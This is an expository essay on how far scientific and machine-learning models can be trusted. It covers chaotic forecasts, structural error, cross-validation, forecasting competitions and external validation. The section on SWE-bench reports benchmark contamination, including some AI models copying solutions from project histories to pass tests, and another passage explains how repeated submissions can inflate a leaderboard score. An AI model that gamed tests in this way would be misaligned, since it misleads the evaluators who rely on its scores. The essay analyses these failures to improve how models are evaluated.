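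Blocks worlds are useful because they can expose a difficulty clearly. Suppose block C sits on block A, with B beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. An early kind of planner finished one part of the goal before starting the other. If it started by putting A on B, it had to take A off again to move B. If it started by putting B on C, it had to dismantle the pile to free A at the bottom. The right plan puts C on the table, B on C and then A on B, so the planner must begin work on one part of the goal, switch to the other and come back. Researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, and it led them to design planners that could interleave the steps towards different goals.

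The anomaly was a real discovery because a planner that cannot handle interfering goals with three blocks will not handle them in a factory. Success with three blocks is much weaker evidence, since it may depend on the blocks world having left something out. Later AI systems learned to recognise objects from raw images, but this took far more data and computing power than planning with blocks did. That supports Brooks's view of where the difficulty lay, though not his further claim that intelligent machines could largely do without internal representations.

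### Small omissions with large effects

Blocks-world researchers knew they had left out vision. Other omissions look safe because the missing process is weak or occurs in only a tiny part of the system. Two examples from *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2018) are the viscosity of air and chemical reactions on the surfaces of clouds.

Viscosity is a fluid's internal friction. Air has very little of it, and over most of the space around an aeroplane it has almost no effect on the flow. The standard formula for lift does not even mention it:

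lift per metre of wing = air density × airspeed × circulation

*Circulation* measures the net flow of air in a loop around the wing. Air with no viscosity that started at rest would never develop circulation, so the wing would produce no lift. Real air develops it because friction acts in a thin layer next to the wing. On a wing one metre from front to back, flying at 50 metres per second, this layer is at most about two centimetres thick.

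Engineers repaired the simple model, without calculating friction everywhere, by requiring the air to leave the wing's sharp rear edge smoothly, as it does in reality. This condition determines the circulation. For a thin, flat wing tilted by 5 degrees, the repaired model gives a lift coefficient of 0.55 instead of zero. It still can't predict when the wing will stall or how much drag it has, because these depend on what happens inside the layer. The bubbles that Drela's optimiser tried to fill also form in this layer.

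By the early 1980s, scientists knew that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Their models included reactions between gases and predicted losses of a few per cent over many decades. In 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had already fallen by roughly a third, a loss now known as the ozone hole.

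Most of the chlorine is normally held in compounds that do not attack ozone, and reactions between gases release it slowly. But in the Antarctic winter, thin clouds form at high altitude, and two of these compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles to release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms that destroy ozone quickly. Nabergall and colleagues observe that a model without these reactions would not have produced the ozone hole from any starting conditions. Comparing models that all left out this chemistry would not have revealed the problem either.

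### A fish pond with a slightly wrong equation

Much subtler errors can ruin a forecast if the system magnifies them. *Structural model error* is a difference between the form of a model's equations and the system's dynamics that no choice of parameters removes. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, illustrate it with an imaginary pond of fast-breeding fish. Let r be the density of fish this week, as a share of the most that the pond can hold. A modeller predicts next week's density with the equation:

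next r = 4r(1 − r)

The fish actually follow a slightly different one, in which ε is 0.1:

next r = (1 − ε) × 4r(1 − r) + ε × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³)

Given the same density this week, the two equations give densities for next week that differ by at most 0.005. The difference is largest at a density of 0.853, where the model gives 0.500 and the true equation 0.495. Changing the model's multiplier from 4 to 3.986 would cut the largest difference to about 0.0035, but no multiplier would remove it.

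The table follows both equations from a density of exactly 0.2.

| Week | Model | Pond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.790 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.896 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.931 |

The model is *chaotic*, meaning small differences grow until they are as large as the system allows. Here they double each week on average. Seven doublings turn an error of 0.005 into 0.64, so the forecast fails at around week 8.

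Forecasters have long known that chaos magnifies errors in measuring the starting state, which is the "butterfly effect". They usually respond with an *ensemble*, running the model from many starting points that fit the measurements and treating the share of runs that end in each range as its probability. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting points through both equations and sorted the results into 32 equal ranges of density. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well at weeks 2 and 4, but by week 8 they hardly overlapped, and the model gave high probabilities to densities that would not occur.

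### Why an ensemble of starting points does not help

Suppose the modeller knows only that the initial density is between 0.1998 and 0.2002. At week 8, the model's runs from that range give densities between 0.34 and 0.47, whereas the real density is between 0.89 and 0.96. The ensemble allows for uncertainty about the initial density, but every run uses the same wrong equation, so adding more runs only shows the wrong range in more detail. Measuring the initial density perfectly doesn't help either, as the table shows.

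A less precise measurement would have kept the modeller from being misled. If the initial density could be off by 0.005 in either direction, the runs would cover the whole range from 0 to 1 by week 8. The forecast would be useless, but nobody would mistake it for a confident prediction. Frigg and colleagues draw the same distinction between uninformative and misleading forecasts.

They repeated the experiment with 2,048 different sets of starting points, in case the first set had been unlucky. At week 8, the model's probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, they were about as far apart as in the first experiment.

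Relying on forecasts that look good can also lose money. Frigg and colleagues imagined a casino that sets its odds from the model and takes bets on the density of fish four weeks ahead, when the two sets of probabilities still look similar. Nine gamblers, who know no more than the casino, each start with £1,000. Every round, each bets a tenth of their money on outcomes within one band of probability, such as those the model gives between a 1 in 16 and a 1 in 8 chance. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine had multiplied their money at least tenfold. When the researchers gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game from 2,048 sets of starting points, most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds and none lasted more than 40.

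The losses come mainly from outcomes to which the model assigns far too low a probability. If the model gives an outcome a 1 in 200 chance and the real chance is 1 in 20, a casino that uses the model to set its odds pays £200 on a £1 bet that wins once in 20 tries. It loses an average of £9 per bet. An error of that size would be hard to see on a chart of the probabilities. An insurer that set its premiums from such a model would have the same problem.

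### The hawkmoth dispute

Thompson (2013) proposed the name "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect, for a lack of structural stability. A system is *structurally stable* if any small enough change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour the same, apart from some stretching and bending. Frigg and colleagues use this idea to argue that the pond is not a special case. They cite a 1966 theorem by Stephen Smale, which implies that some systems cannot be approximated by any structurally stable one. They conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should have to argue that it is structurally stable. They admit that they know of no rigorous proof that structurally unstable systems produce diverging probabilities, and call their case for this link a plausibility argument.

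Nabergall and colleagues reply that the theorem concerns something much weaker than chaos. In a chaotic system, almost all nearby starting points separate quickly. Structural stability requires every system in some neighbourhood to behave alike, so a single exception breaks it, even though all the others may give excellent predictions. It also doesn't measure how large an error becomes or how soon. The solar system is structurally unstable by their account, yet astronomers' models predict its behaviour very well.

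They also deny that Smale's theorem shows that instability is common. A set of systems can have members arbitrarily close to every system and still make up a vanishingly small share of the total, as fractions do among the real numbers. The theorem also covers only equations that can be run backwards. The pond model cannot be, because densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84, so the earlier density cannot be worked out from the later one.

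The critics seem right on these points. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, accepts that Smale's result does not rule out whole classes of stable climate models. But he adds that a difference in the overall pattern of behaviour can matter even when nobody has quantified it. If the real climate can settle into a state that the model lacks, the model's projections may be unreliable for that reason alone.

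Nabergall and colleagues' claim that the pond is an untypical example is less convincing. They prove that a modeller can add a little of any function to an equation like this one and keep the largest one-step error as small as they like. Equations that are similar in this sense can therefore behave in almost any way, and some will stay close to the original indefinitely. They infer that a small one-step error is a poor test of whether two models are alike, and that Frigg and colleagues picked an odd case. But the pond model doubles errors whatever their source. Most persistent errors of about 0.005 a week would spoil its forecast in about two months, and an equation would stay close only if its errors happened to cancel.

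The same arithmetic counts against Frigg and colleagues' broader claim. The forecast fails quickly because the pond is chaotic, not because it is nonlinear or lacks structural stability. In a system that damps disturbances, an error of 0.005 a week might never add up to a large one. Whether a small structural error matters depends on how fast the system magnifies it and how far ahead people want to forecast.

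Nabergall and colleagues report that climate scientists and meteorologists usually find that small changes to a model's structure make little difference to its results. They also give exceptions. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy reached the American coast in 2012, the European weather centre's ensemble predicted very accurately that it would hit New York, while the American ensemble, whose model differed only slightly in structure, predicted that it would head out to sea. Some ocean models predict that global warming will cause a major Atlantic current to collapse, while others that treat mixing similarly do not. Nabergall and colleagues also accept that structural error is the main source of growing error in weather forecasts. They conclude that people have to examine the evidence case by case.

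Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail. They maintain that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits in principle how well the model can produce probabilities fit for making decisions. Lam points out that both sides agree structural error can be a serious problem, and that they differ mainly over how widespread it is and what structural stability has to do with it.

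The pond example shows that a model can be nearly right about every step and agree with reality for several weeks, then give confident probabilities that are badly wrong. A nearly correct model therefore need not give nearly correct forecasts. Nabergall and colleagues have shown that the theorems do not establish how often this happens and so cannot justify presuming that every nonlinear model is unreliable, but they have not shown that any particular model is reliable. The modellers' experience they cite comes from comparing versions of models with each other, and before 1985 such comparisons would have been falsely reassuring about ozone.

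### Weather, climate and long-run averages

The dispute matters most for climate projections. An early draft of *An antidote for hawkmoths* (2017) argues that Frigg and colleagues' reasoning, if fully accepted, would undermine even the finding that people are warming the planet, because scientists need models to separate human causes from natural ones. Frigg and colleagues say that their argument casts no doubt on human-caused climate change, which basic physics and observations support. They are criticising detailed forecasts such as those from the British project UKCP09, which gave probabilities for local weather as far ahead as the 2090s, including the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080.

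Goodwin and Winsberg, in *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016), treat the case against climate models as an argument by analogy with the pond and look for places where the analogy fails. The early draft credits them with one such difference, that a climate projection estimates how long-run averages will shift if, for example, carbon dioxide rises, and is not meant to depend on today's weather.

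The pond example partly supports this reply. When Frigg and colleagues ran both equations for 16 and then 32 weeks, the two sets of probabilities became similar again, because each had settled into its long-run pattern. The model would therefore have predicted reasonably well how often the pond is nearly empty, even though it was useless for predicting week 8. But Frigg and colleagues warn that similar equations need not have similar long-run patterns, and that a changing climate has no fixed pattern to settle into. A missing process like the cloud chemistry could also shift the averages.

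*Predicting under Structural Uncertainty* (Bschir and Braunack-Mayer, 2018) argues that Frigg and colleagues underrate the statistical tools for handling uncertainty about a model's form, and so exaggerate the problem in general. But it concedes that this uncertainty seriously limits climate science, because of specific features of climate models.

### Allowing for an equation that may be wrong

An ordinary ensemble varies only the starting point. One way to vary the equations too is to average the forecasts of many models, but Frigg and colleagues object that nobody can define the set of all possible models or say how much weight each deserves, and that the available models may all be wrong.

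Another way is to add random errors while the model runs. Lam describes climate researchers who do this, partly to represent processes that their models leave out. In the pond, a modeller who knew that the equation could be wrong by up to 0.005 could add a random error of up to that size each week. The true path would then be among those the ensemble could follow. By week 8 the runs would be widely scattered, so the modeller would lose the precise forecast, which was unreliable anyway. The method requires a fair estimate of the weekly error, and it would not have helped with ozone, where the effect of the missing chemistry was far larger than any random error a modeller would have thought to add.

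Frigg and colleagues suggest no longer treating a model's output as probabilities. In their casino, the model's owner could refuse to offer odds longer than some limit, whatever the model's output. When they set the odds as if every outcome had a chance of at least 5 per cent, two gamblers still made money. At 10 per cent one did, and at 20 per cent none did. The minimum chance a casino must assume to survive is then a rough measure of how inadequate its model is.

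However, these odds no longer correspond to probabilities. With a lower limit of 20 per cent, an outcome with a modelled probability of 95 per cent keeps that figure, while its opposite rises from 5 to 20 per cent, so the two add up to 115 per cent. Most methods for making decisions under uncertainty need figures that add up to 100. Rescaling them would not restore the missing probabilities and might make the odds too long again. Frigg and colleagues leave open how to make decisions with such odds.

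## Testing a model on data like those it was built from

If modellers can't tell from the equations whether a model is good enough, they can compare its predictions with data not used to build it. The easiest data to get usually come from the same source as the original. For example, someone with ten years of a hospital's records can build a model on some of the patients and test it on the rest.

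### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a chemist measures a reaction's yield once at each of five temperatures: 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees. Let x be −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 at these temperatures. The true average yield, which the chemist doesn't know, is 50 + 5x − 0.5x² per cent, so it rises with temperature in a slight curve. Each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

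Imagine that the chemist repeated all five measurements many times and fitted a new curve each time. The average squared error in predicting a new measurement, y, at a given temperature would be:

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (f(x) − E[f̂(x)])² + Var[f̂(x)] + σ²

Here f(x) is the true average yield and f̂(x) is the fitted curve's prediction. The first term is the square of the *bias*, which is how far the average fitted curve is from the truth. The second is the *variance*, which is how much the fitted curve changes from one set of measurements to the next. The third is the *noise* in the new measurement, which no curve can predict. The table averages each term over the five temperatures.

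| Fitted curve | Error on the measurements used | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Error on new measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 57.9 | 50.7 | 1.8 | 9 | 61.5 |
| Straight line | 6.1 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 9 | 13.3 |
| Quadratic (the true shape) | 3.6 | 0 | 5.4 | 9 | 14.4 |
| Quartic | 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 9 | 18.0 |

The straight line predicts better than the quadratic, even though the quadratic has the right shape. Ignoring the bend adds 0.7 to the error, whereas estimating it from five noisy measurements adds 1.8. The quartic fits every measurement exactly, including their errors, and predicts worse than either.

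With n measurements spread evenly over the same temperatures, each extra coefficient adds 9/n to the variance. With 10 measurements the line is still slightly better, but with 15 the quadratic is better. A simple model can therefore be the right choice for a small dataset but not for a larger one from the same experiment.

### Estimating the error on new data

The chemist cannot fill in this table without knowing the true curve. The most direct substitute is a *held-out test*, in which the modeller keeps some data aside while building the model and then measures its error on them. For a model that gives right or wrong answers, Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that its measured accuracy on n cases is within this distance of its true accuracy:

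√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 cases and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin is 4.3 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any model, however complicated, but the cases must be independent and the modeller must settle on the model before seeing the results. It covers only new cases from the same source. A test on one hospital's patients gives no guarantee about another hospital's patients, or about the same hospital's patients five years later.

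The margin widens if people use the same test to choose between models, because of the optimizer's curse. For k models fixed in advance, 2k/δ replaces 2/δ in the formula, so the margin for 160 models is 6.6 points. The error can be larger if people see their scores and try again. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random guesses to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, reverses all the answers in every set that scores below half, and takes a majority vote of the 100 sets on each question. The vote will score about 60 per cent on that test and 50 per cent on any other.

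*Cross-validation* makes fuller use of a small dataset. The modeller divides the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model to nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until every part has served as the test. The average error is an estimate for a model fitted to nine-tenths of the data, so it tends to slightly overstate the error of a model fitted to all the data. Cross-validation assumes that the parts are independent, which they are not if, for instance, scans of the same patient fall into different parts.

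Every step that uses the outcomes has to happen inside the cross-validation. Suppose a researcher has 50 patients, half of whom recovered, and 5,000 yes-or-no variables unrelated to recovery. By luck, the best of these variables will agree with the outcome in about 38 patients. If the researcher picks it using all 50 patients and then cross-validates, it will appear about 75 per cent accurate. If the researcher instead picks a variable again in each round, using only the nine-tenths of the data set aside for training, the estimate will fall to around 50 per cent.

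In the 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate predictive error without setting any data aside. *Akaike's information criterion* (AIC) is:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability (or probability density) the fitted model assigns to the data. Lower scores are better. If the errors are normal with a known standard deviation σ, the criterion is the sum of the squared errors divided by σ², plus 2k and a constant that is the same for every model.

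The 2k term corrects for the fact that a model fits the data it was built from better than it fits new data. In the chemist's table, the error on new measurements exceeds the error on old ones by exactly 2kσ²/n, which is 7.2 for the line, 10.8 for the quadratic and 18 for the quartic. In other problems the correction is approximate, and it relies on a large sample, a model reasonably close to the truth and a parameter count that reflects the model's flexibility.

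Suppose the chemist's five yields are 40, 42, 53, 54 and 57 per cent. The next table gives the average squared error on those measurements, the average when cross-validation leaves out one measurement at a time, and Akaike's score without the constant.

| Fitted curve | Error on the five measurements | Leaving one out | Akaike's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 47.0 | 73.4 | 28.1 |
| Straight line | 4.6 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
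| Quadratic | 3.7 | 31.5 | 8.1 |
| Quartic | 0 | Four points don't determine a quartic | 10.0 |

Cross-validation and Akaike's score both favour the line. Cross-validation penalises the quadratic much more heavily because, without the measurement at 60 degrees, the curve has to extrapolate and predicts 30 instead of 40. Akaike's score depends on knowing the noise. If the chemist had to estimate the noise from the errors of each fit, the quartic would get the best possible score because its perfect fit would imply no noise.

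### Forecasting competitions

The M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982, apply held-out tests on a large scale. Organisers release the earlier part of each time series and score entries on the later part. *The M4 Competition* (2020) covers 61 methods and 100,000 series. SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020) reports that all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than a combination of three simple methods. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions*, Makridakis concluded that single methods of either kind were "of limited value" and that forecasters should combine them.

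Averaging forecasts helps because their errors partly cancel. If two unbiased forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 10 each and a correlation of 0.5, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 8.7. Equal weights also add no estimation error, as with equal-weight portfolios.

Machine learning did much better in the next competition, M5. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes how 5,507 teams forecast 28 days of Walmart's sales in 42,840 series, which ranged from one product in one store to total sales across ten stores. The strongest simple benchmark forecast each product in each store by exponential smoothing, which gives recent sales the most weight, and then added up the results. The winner averaged six machine-learning models for each series, and his error was 22.4 per cent lower than the benchmark's. In M4, the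 winning method had beaten the corresponding benchmark by less than 10 per cent, and a plain median of four statistical methods was about as accurate as the top two entries.

Variance can explain the difference. Most of the M4 series were unrelated, whereas the Walmart series covered the same days and tended to move together. A model could therefore learn a pattern such as the effect of a holiday from thousands of series. Teams also had data on prices and promotions. The advantage nearly vanished where noise dominated. The top 50 teams beat the benchmark by an average of 40 per cent on total sales but only 3 per cent on sales of individual products.

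Only 7.5 per cent of teams beat the exponential smoothing benchmark, and fewer than half beat a forecast that repeated the last value. Many may not have tried hard, since most made a single submission. Even so, a retailer that adopts the same kind of software as the winner may not get the same accuracy.

Teams also found it difficult to choose between their own methods. If each team had entered its most accurate submission, 12.2 per cent of teams would have beaten the benchmark, and Makridakis and colleagues suspect that misleading validation scores led teams to pick worse ones. Part of that difference comes from hindsight, because whichever of several submissions does best on the final data will owe something to luck. But validation probably mattered too, since the top four teams had all checked their methods on at least the last four 28-day periods available, and the winner looked at how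 much the errors varied as well as their average.

The ranking also depended on the measure. The competition gave more weight to products that earned more money. When the organisers instead ranked the top 50 teams by their accuracy on each series, weighting all series equally, those that had come 8th, 10th and 11th did best.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether anyone could predict what would happen to particular families. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results from 160 teams. The data came from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000 and included 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades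 and whether the family had been evicted.

The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half the families. They used part of the other half for a public leaderboard and kept the rest hidden until the end, which prevented teams from tuning their entries to the final test. They scored accuracy as:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the training average for everyone)

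A perfect set of predictions would score 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than if the same guess had been made for everyone. The organisers picked the best of 160 entries using the hidden data, which makes these scores too high, though they expect the effect to be small.

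A simple benchmark with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. Combining the teams' predictions hardly helped, because they were closer to each other than to the actual outcomes. All the teams made large errors about the same families, such as those that had been evicted.

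Salganik and colleagues argue that, because so many teams took part, one researcher's methods can't easily explain the poor results. The data could still be the cause. Noise in the bias–variance formula includes anything that the available variables can't predict, so better variables might reduce it. About 2,100 families is also a small sample for learning how thousands of variables interact. The organisers stress that the results apply to six outcomes in one study.

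Researchers had published more than 750 journal articles using the same data, and the organisers ask how so much apparent understanding can coexist with such poor predictions. One of their answers is that people can understand causes without being able to predict individual cases. For example, if half of a group of children receive tutoring that raises their marks by a fifth of a standard deviation, the tutoring accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variance in marks. The tutoring could be well worth paying for, but knowing who received it would barely improve a prediction of any one child's marks.

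### The dispute over simplicity

Ockham's razor is the principle that people should prefer simpler explanations. A common defence of it, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that simpler theories often predict more accurately, even though they fit existing data less well. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* that simplicity is an unreliable proxy for predictive accuracy and other things that scientists want from a model.

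They point out that people may call a model "simple" because it has few parts, or because it is inflexible and can fit only a narrow range of results. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many parts but makes extremely precise predictions. By contrast, a nonlinear equation with a single adjustable parameter can trace the outline of an elephant.

Very large models also don't follow the pattern in the chemist's table. Dubova and colleagues show polynomials fitted to noisy data from a cubic curve. A straight line predicts new data badly, a cubic predicts it well, a polynomial of degree 20 predicts it badly, and one of degree 1,000 predicts it well. This is *double descent*, in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a model gains parameters. When a model has just enough parameters to pass through every point, only one curve fits,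 and it may swing wildly between the points. With many more parameters, countless curves fit, and common fitting methods tend to find a smooth one.

Extra parameters can help a model predict new cases, but only if the fitting method spreads the noise across many coefficients without doing the same to the real pattern. Suppose an outcome depends on inputs that are each +1 or −1, and someone measures it once with an error of 1. A model with one coefficient absorbs the whole error into it, which shifts every later prediction by 1. A model with 100 coefficients can spread the error evenly, with a hundredth in each. For a new case with random inputs, these hundredths mostly cancel, leaving a shift of about 0.1. But the fit spreads any real effect just as thinly, so if the outcome depended on one input, the model would recover only a hundredth of that input's effect.

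Double descent undermines the practice of judging a model's flexibility by counting its parameters. Akaike's criterion, for example, would add a penalty of 2,002 to the polynomial of degree 1,000 because it has 1,001 coefficients. Double descent doesn't show that a model can do without constraints, since the fitting method supplies them. A held-out test still works, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how the model was built. Dubova and colleagues note that how well models with so many parameters generalise to entirely new settings is still an open question.

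They argue more broadly that simplifying helps when the assumptions behind it are right. Most untested drugs do nothing, so assuming that a new one has no effect will usually improve predictions. Aspirin is known to do a lot in the body, so assuming that it has no side effects would make predictions worse. They suggest that scientists who know little about a subject could start with a complex model, find out what it has learned and then compress it. Psychologists did this with about 40 million answers to moral dilemmas, using a machine-learning model's successes to improve simpler theories of moral judgement.

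Dubova and colleagues do not claim that complex models are generally better, and the competition results would not support that claim. Complexity helped the leading M5 teams, who had plenty of related data, but it hardly helped at all in the Fragile Families Challenge. Occam's razor survives only as a practical rule that every comparison should include a simple model and that a complicated model should have to beat it on new data. Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers make this comparison before using complex predictive models, and that they also consider whether any improvement is worth the cost.

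### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A held-out score can be wrong by far more than the 4.3-point margin if the test problems were in the model's training data or if the marking is poor. Suppose an AI system can solve 60 per cent of a type of problem but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 68 per cent. Adding more problems from the same leaked source would narrow the margin around 68 without bringing the score any closer to 60.

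Both faults affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers used to measure progress. Each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source software projects. The AI system receives the report and the project's code, and has to write a fix. It passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests, mostly written for the human programmer's solution. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three software engineers check each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removing unsuitable ones.

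OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit. OpenAI took the 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of the solution that the description doesn't require | 35.5% |
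| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never gave, so correct solutions that used another name failed. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once. The description mentioned only one, but the tests checked all three.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing, so the 59.4 per cent should not be read as an estimate for the whole set. That share amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. If nobody could pass any of those fairly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent. The best reported score had recently risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, which left little room to measure real improvement.

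OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. It tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, sometimes word for word. Another clue was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required an option that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the version of the software that had introduced that option.

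Unfair tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but these faults do not cancel out, because a system that has memorised the original fix can also pass the unfair tests. The benchmark may therefore rank a system that has memorised more of the solutions above one that programs better. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

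OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then checked these more closely, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Human engineers who reviewed the flagged tasks found 249 broken. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could have missed faults in the others.

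Some of the tests were too strict, as before, but others were so incomplete that a partial solution could pass. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a system that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70 per cent. The top score is 80.3 per cent, so the system that achieved it must have passed some broken tasks. It may have guessed what the tests required, passed tests that checked too little or already known the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

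OpenAI has an interest in how people measure its products, but it published examples from the first audit that anyone can check against the public code, and it had to retract its own advice. In both audits, expert reviewers read individual failures and successes and found faults that earlier checks had missed. Slower progress on SWE-bench Verified had led OpenAI to ask whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems, which it could not tell from the overall scores.

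## Testing a model when conditions change

Even a held-out test with sound questions and no leaked answers covers only cases from the source that supplied the training data. Suppose doctors draw in ink around marks they suspect are cancerous before photographing patients' skin. A model trained on the photographs can learn to use the ink as a sign of cancer. It will then do well on held-out photographs from the same doctors, but badly in a clinic that uses it on unmarked skin. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure, because a model can get the best score on the original data only by using a clue that later disappears.

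They also describe *underspecification*, in which many different models would score equally well on held-out data and the training process picks one more or less arbitrarily. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two parameters. Each infected person infects β others a day at first and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a daily rate of:

β − 1/D

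The early data determine only this difference, but the peak depends on the product βD. The table shows three versions that all grow by 0.1 a day.

| Infectious period, D | Infections per day, β | Early growth rate | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 0.50 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 10 days | 0.20 | 0.1 | 15% |
| 20 days | 0.15 | 0.1 | 30% |

Testing the three versions on held-back data from the early weeks would not distinguish them, because all three would pass. Epidemiologists can distinguish them by measuring how long patients stay infectious.

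### Wet years and dry years

Hydrologists use rainfall records to predict how much water a river will carry. They usually calibrate a model on one part of the record and test it on another, but a water company planning for a drier climate needs to know how well the model will perform in conditions that were rare in the past. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed a four-level scheme for making tests as demanding as the model's intended use.

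| Test | Calibrate on | Test on | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-sample | One period | Another period on the same river | Similar conditions, same river |
| Proxy-basin | One river | A similar river nearby | Rivers without flow records |
| Differential split-sample | Wet years | Dry years, or the reverse | A changed climate |
| Proxy-basin differential split-sample | Wet years on one river | Dry years on another | A changed climate on a river without records |

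Suppose the ground in a river's catchment absorbs the first 300 millimetres of rain each year, and 60 per cent of the rest reaches the river. A modeller assumes that a fixed share of all rain reaches it. In wet years, with 900 to 1,100 millimetres of rain, the best-fitting share is about 42 per cent, and the model's predictions are within 5 per cent of the true flow. The model would therefore pass an ordinary test in which it is fitted to some of the wet years and checked against the others. But in a dry year with 600 millimetres of rain, it predicts 252 millimetres of flow, 40 per cent more than the true figure of 180.

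Calibrating on the dry years instead gives a share of 30 per cent. The hydrologist Vormoor calls this kind of shift in best-fit parameters between contrasting periods a lack of robustness over time.

A model with the right equations can still fail the test if calibration gives it the wrong parameter values. Suppose the modeller adds a second parameter, for the rain that the ground absorbs. A share of 42 per cent with no absorption fits the wet years almost as well as the true values do, so calibrating on noisy wet years may produce the wrong pair, which then fails in the dry years. Hydrologists who tried five models on 86 Australian catchments found that the differential test often missed parameter values that would have worked in both wet and dry periods. Before discarding a model that fails, it is therefore worth checking whether any parameter values fit both periods.

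Klemeš called even complete success in testing a necessary but not sufficient condition for an adequate model. The future the company is planning for may also be drier than the driest years on record.

### New hospitals

In *external validation*, a finished model is tested on data from somewhere else, usually by people who did not build it. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat if doctors notice it early. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis warning model from the software company Epic. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

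*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine. The study measured accuracy by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the model scored 0.63 in this study. At a typical alert setting, it missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

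Part of the gap may come from the two sides measuring different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Billing codes are a proxy for the illness, and a model can predict the proxy well without giving doctors a useful warning.

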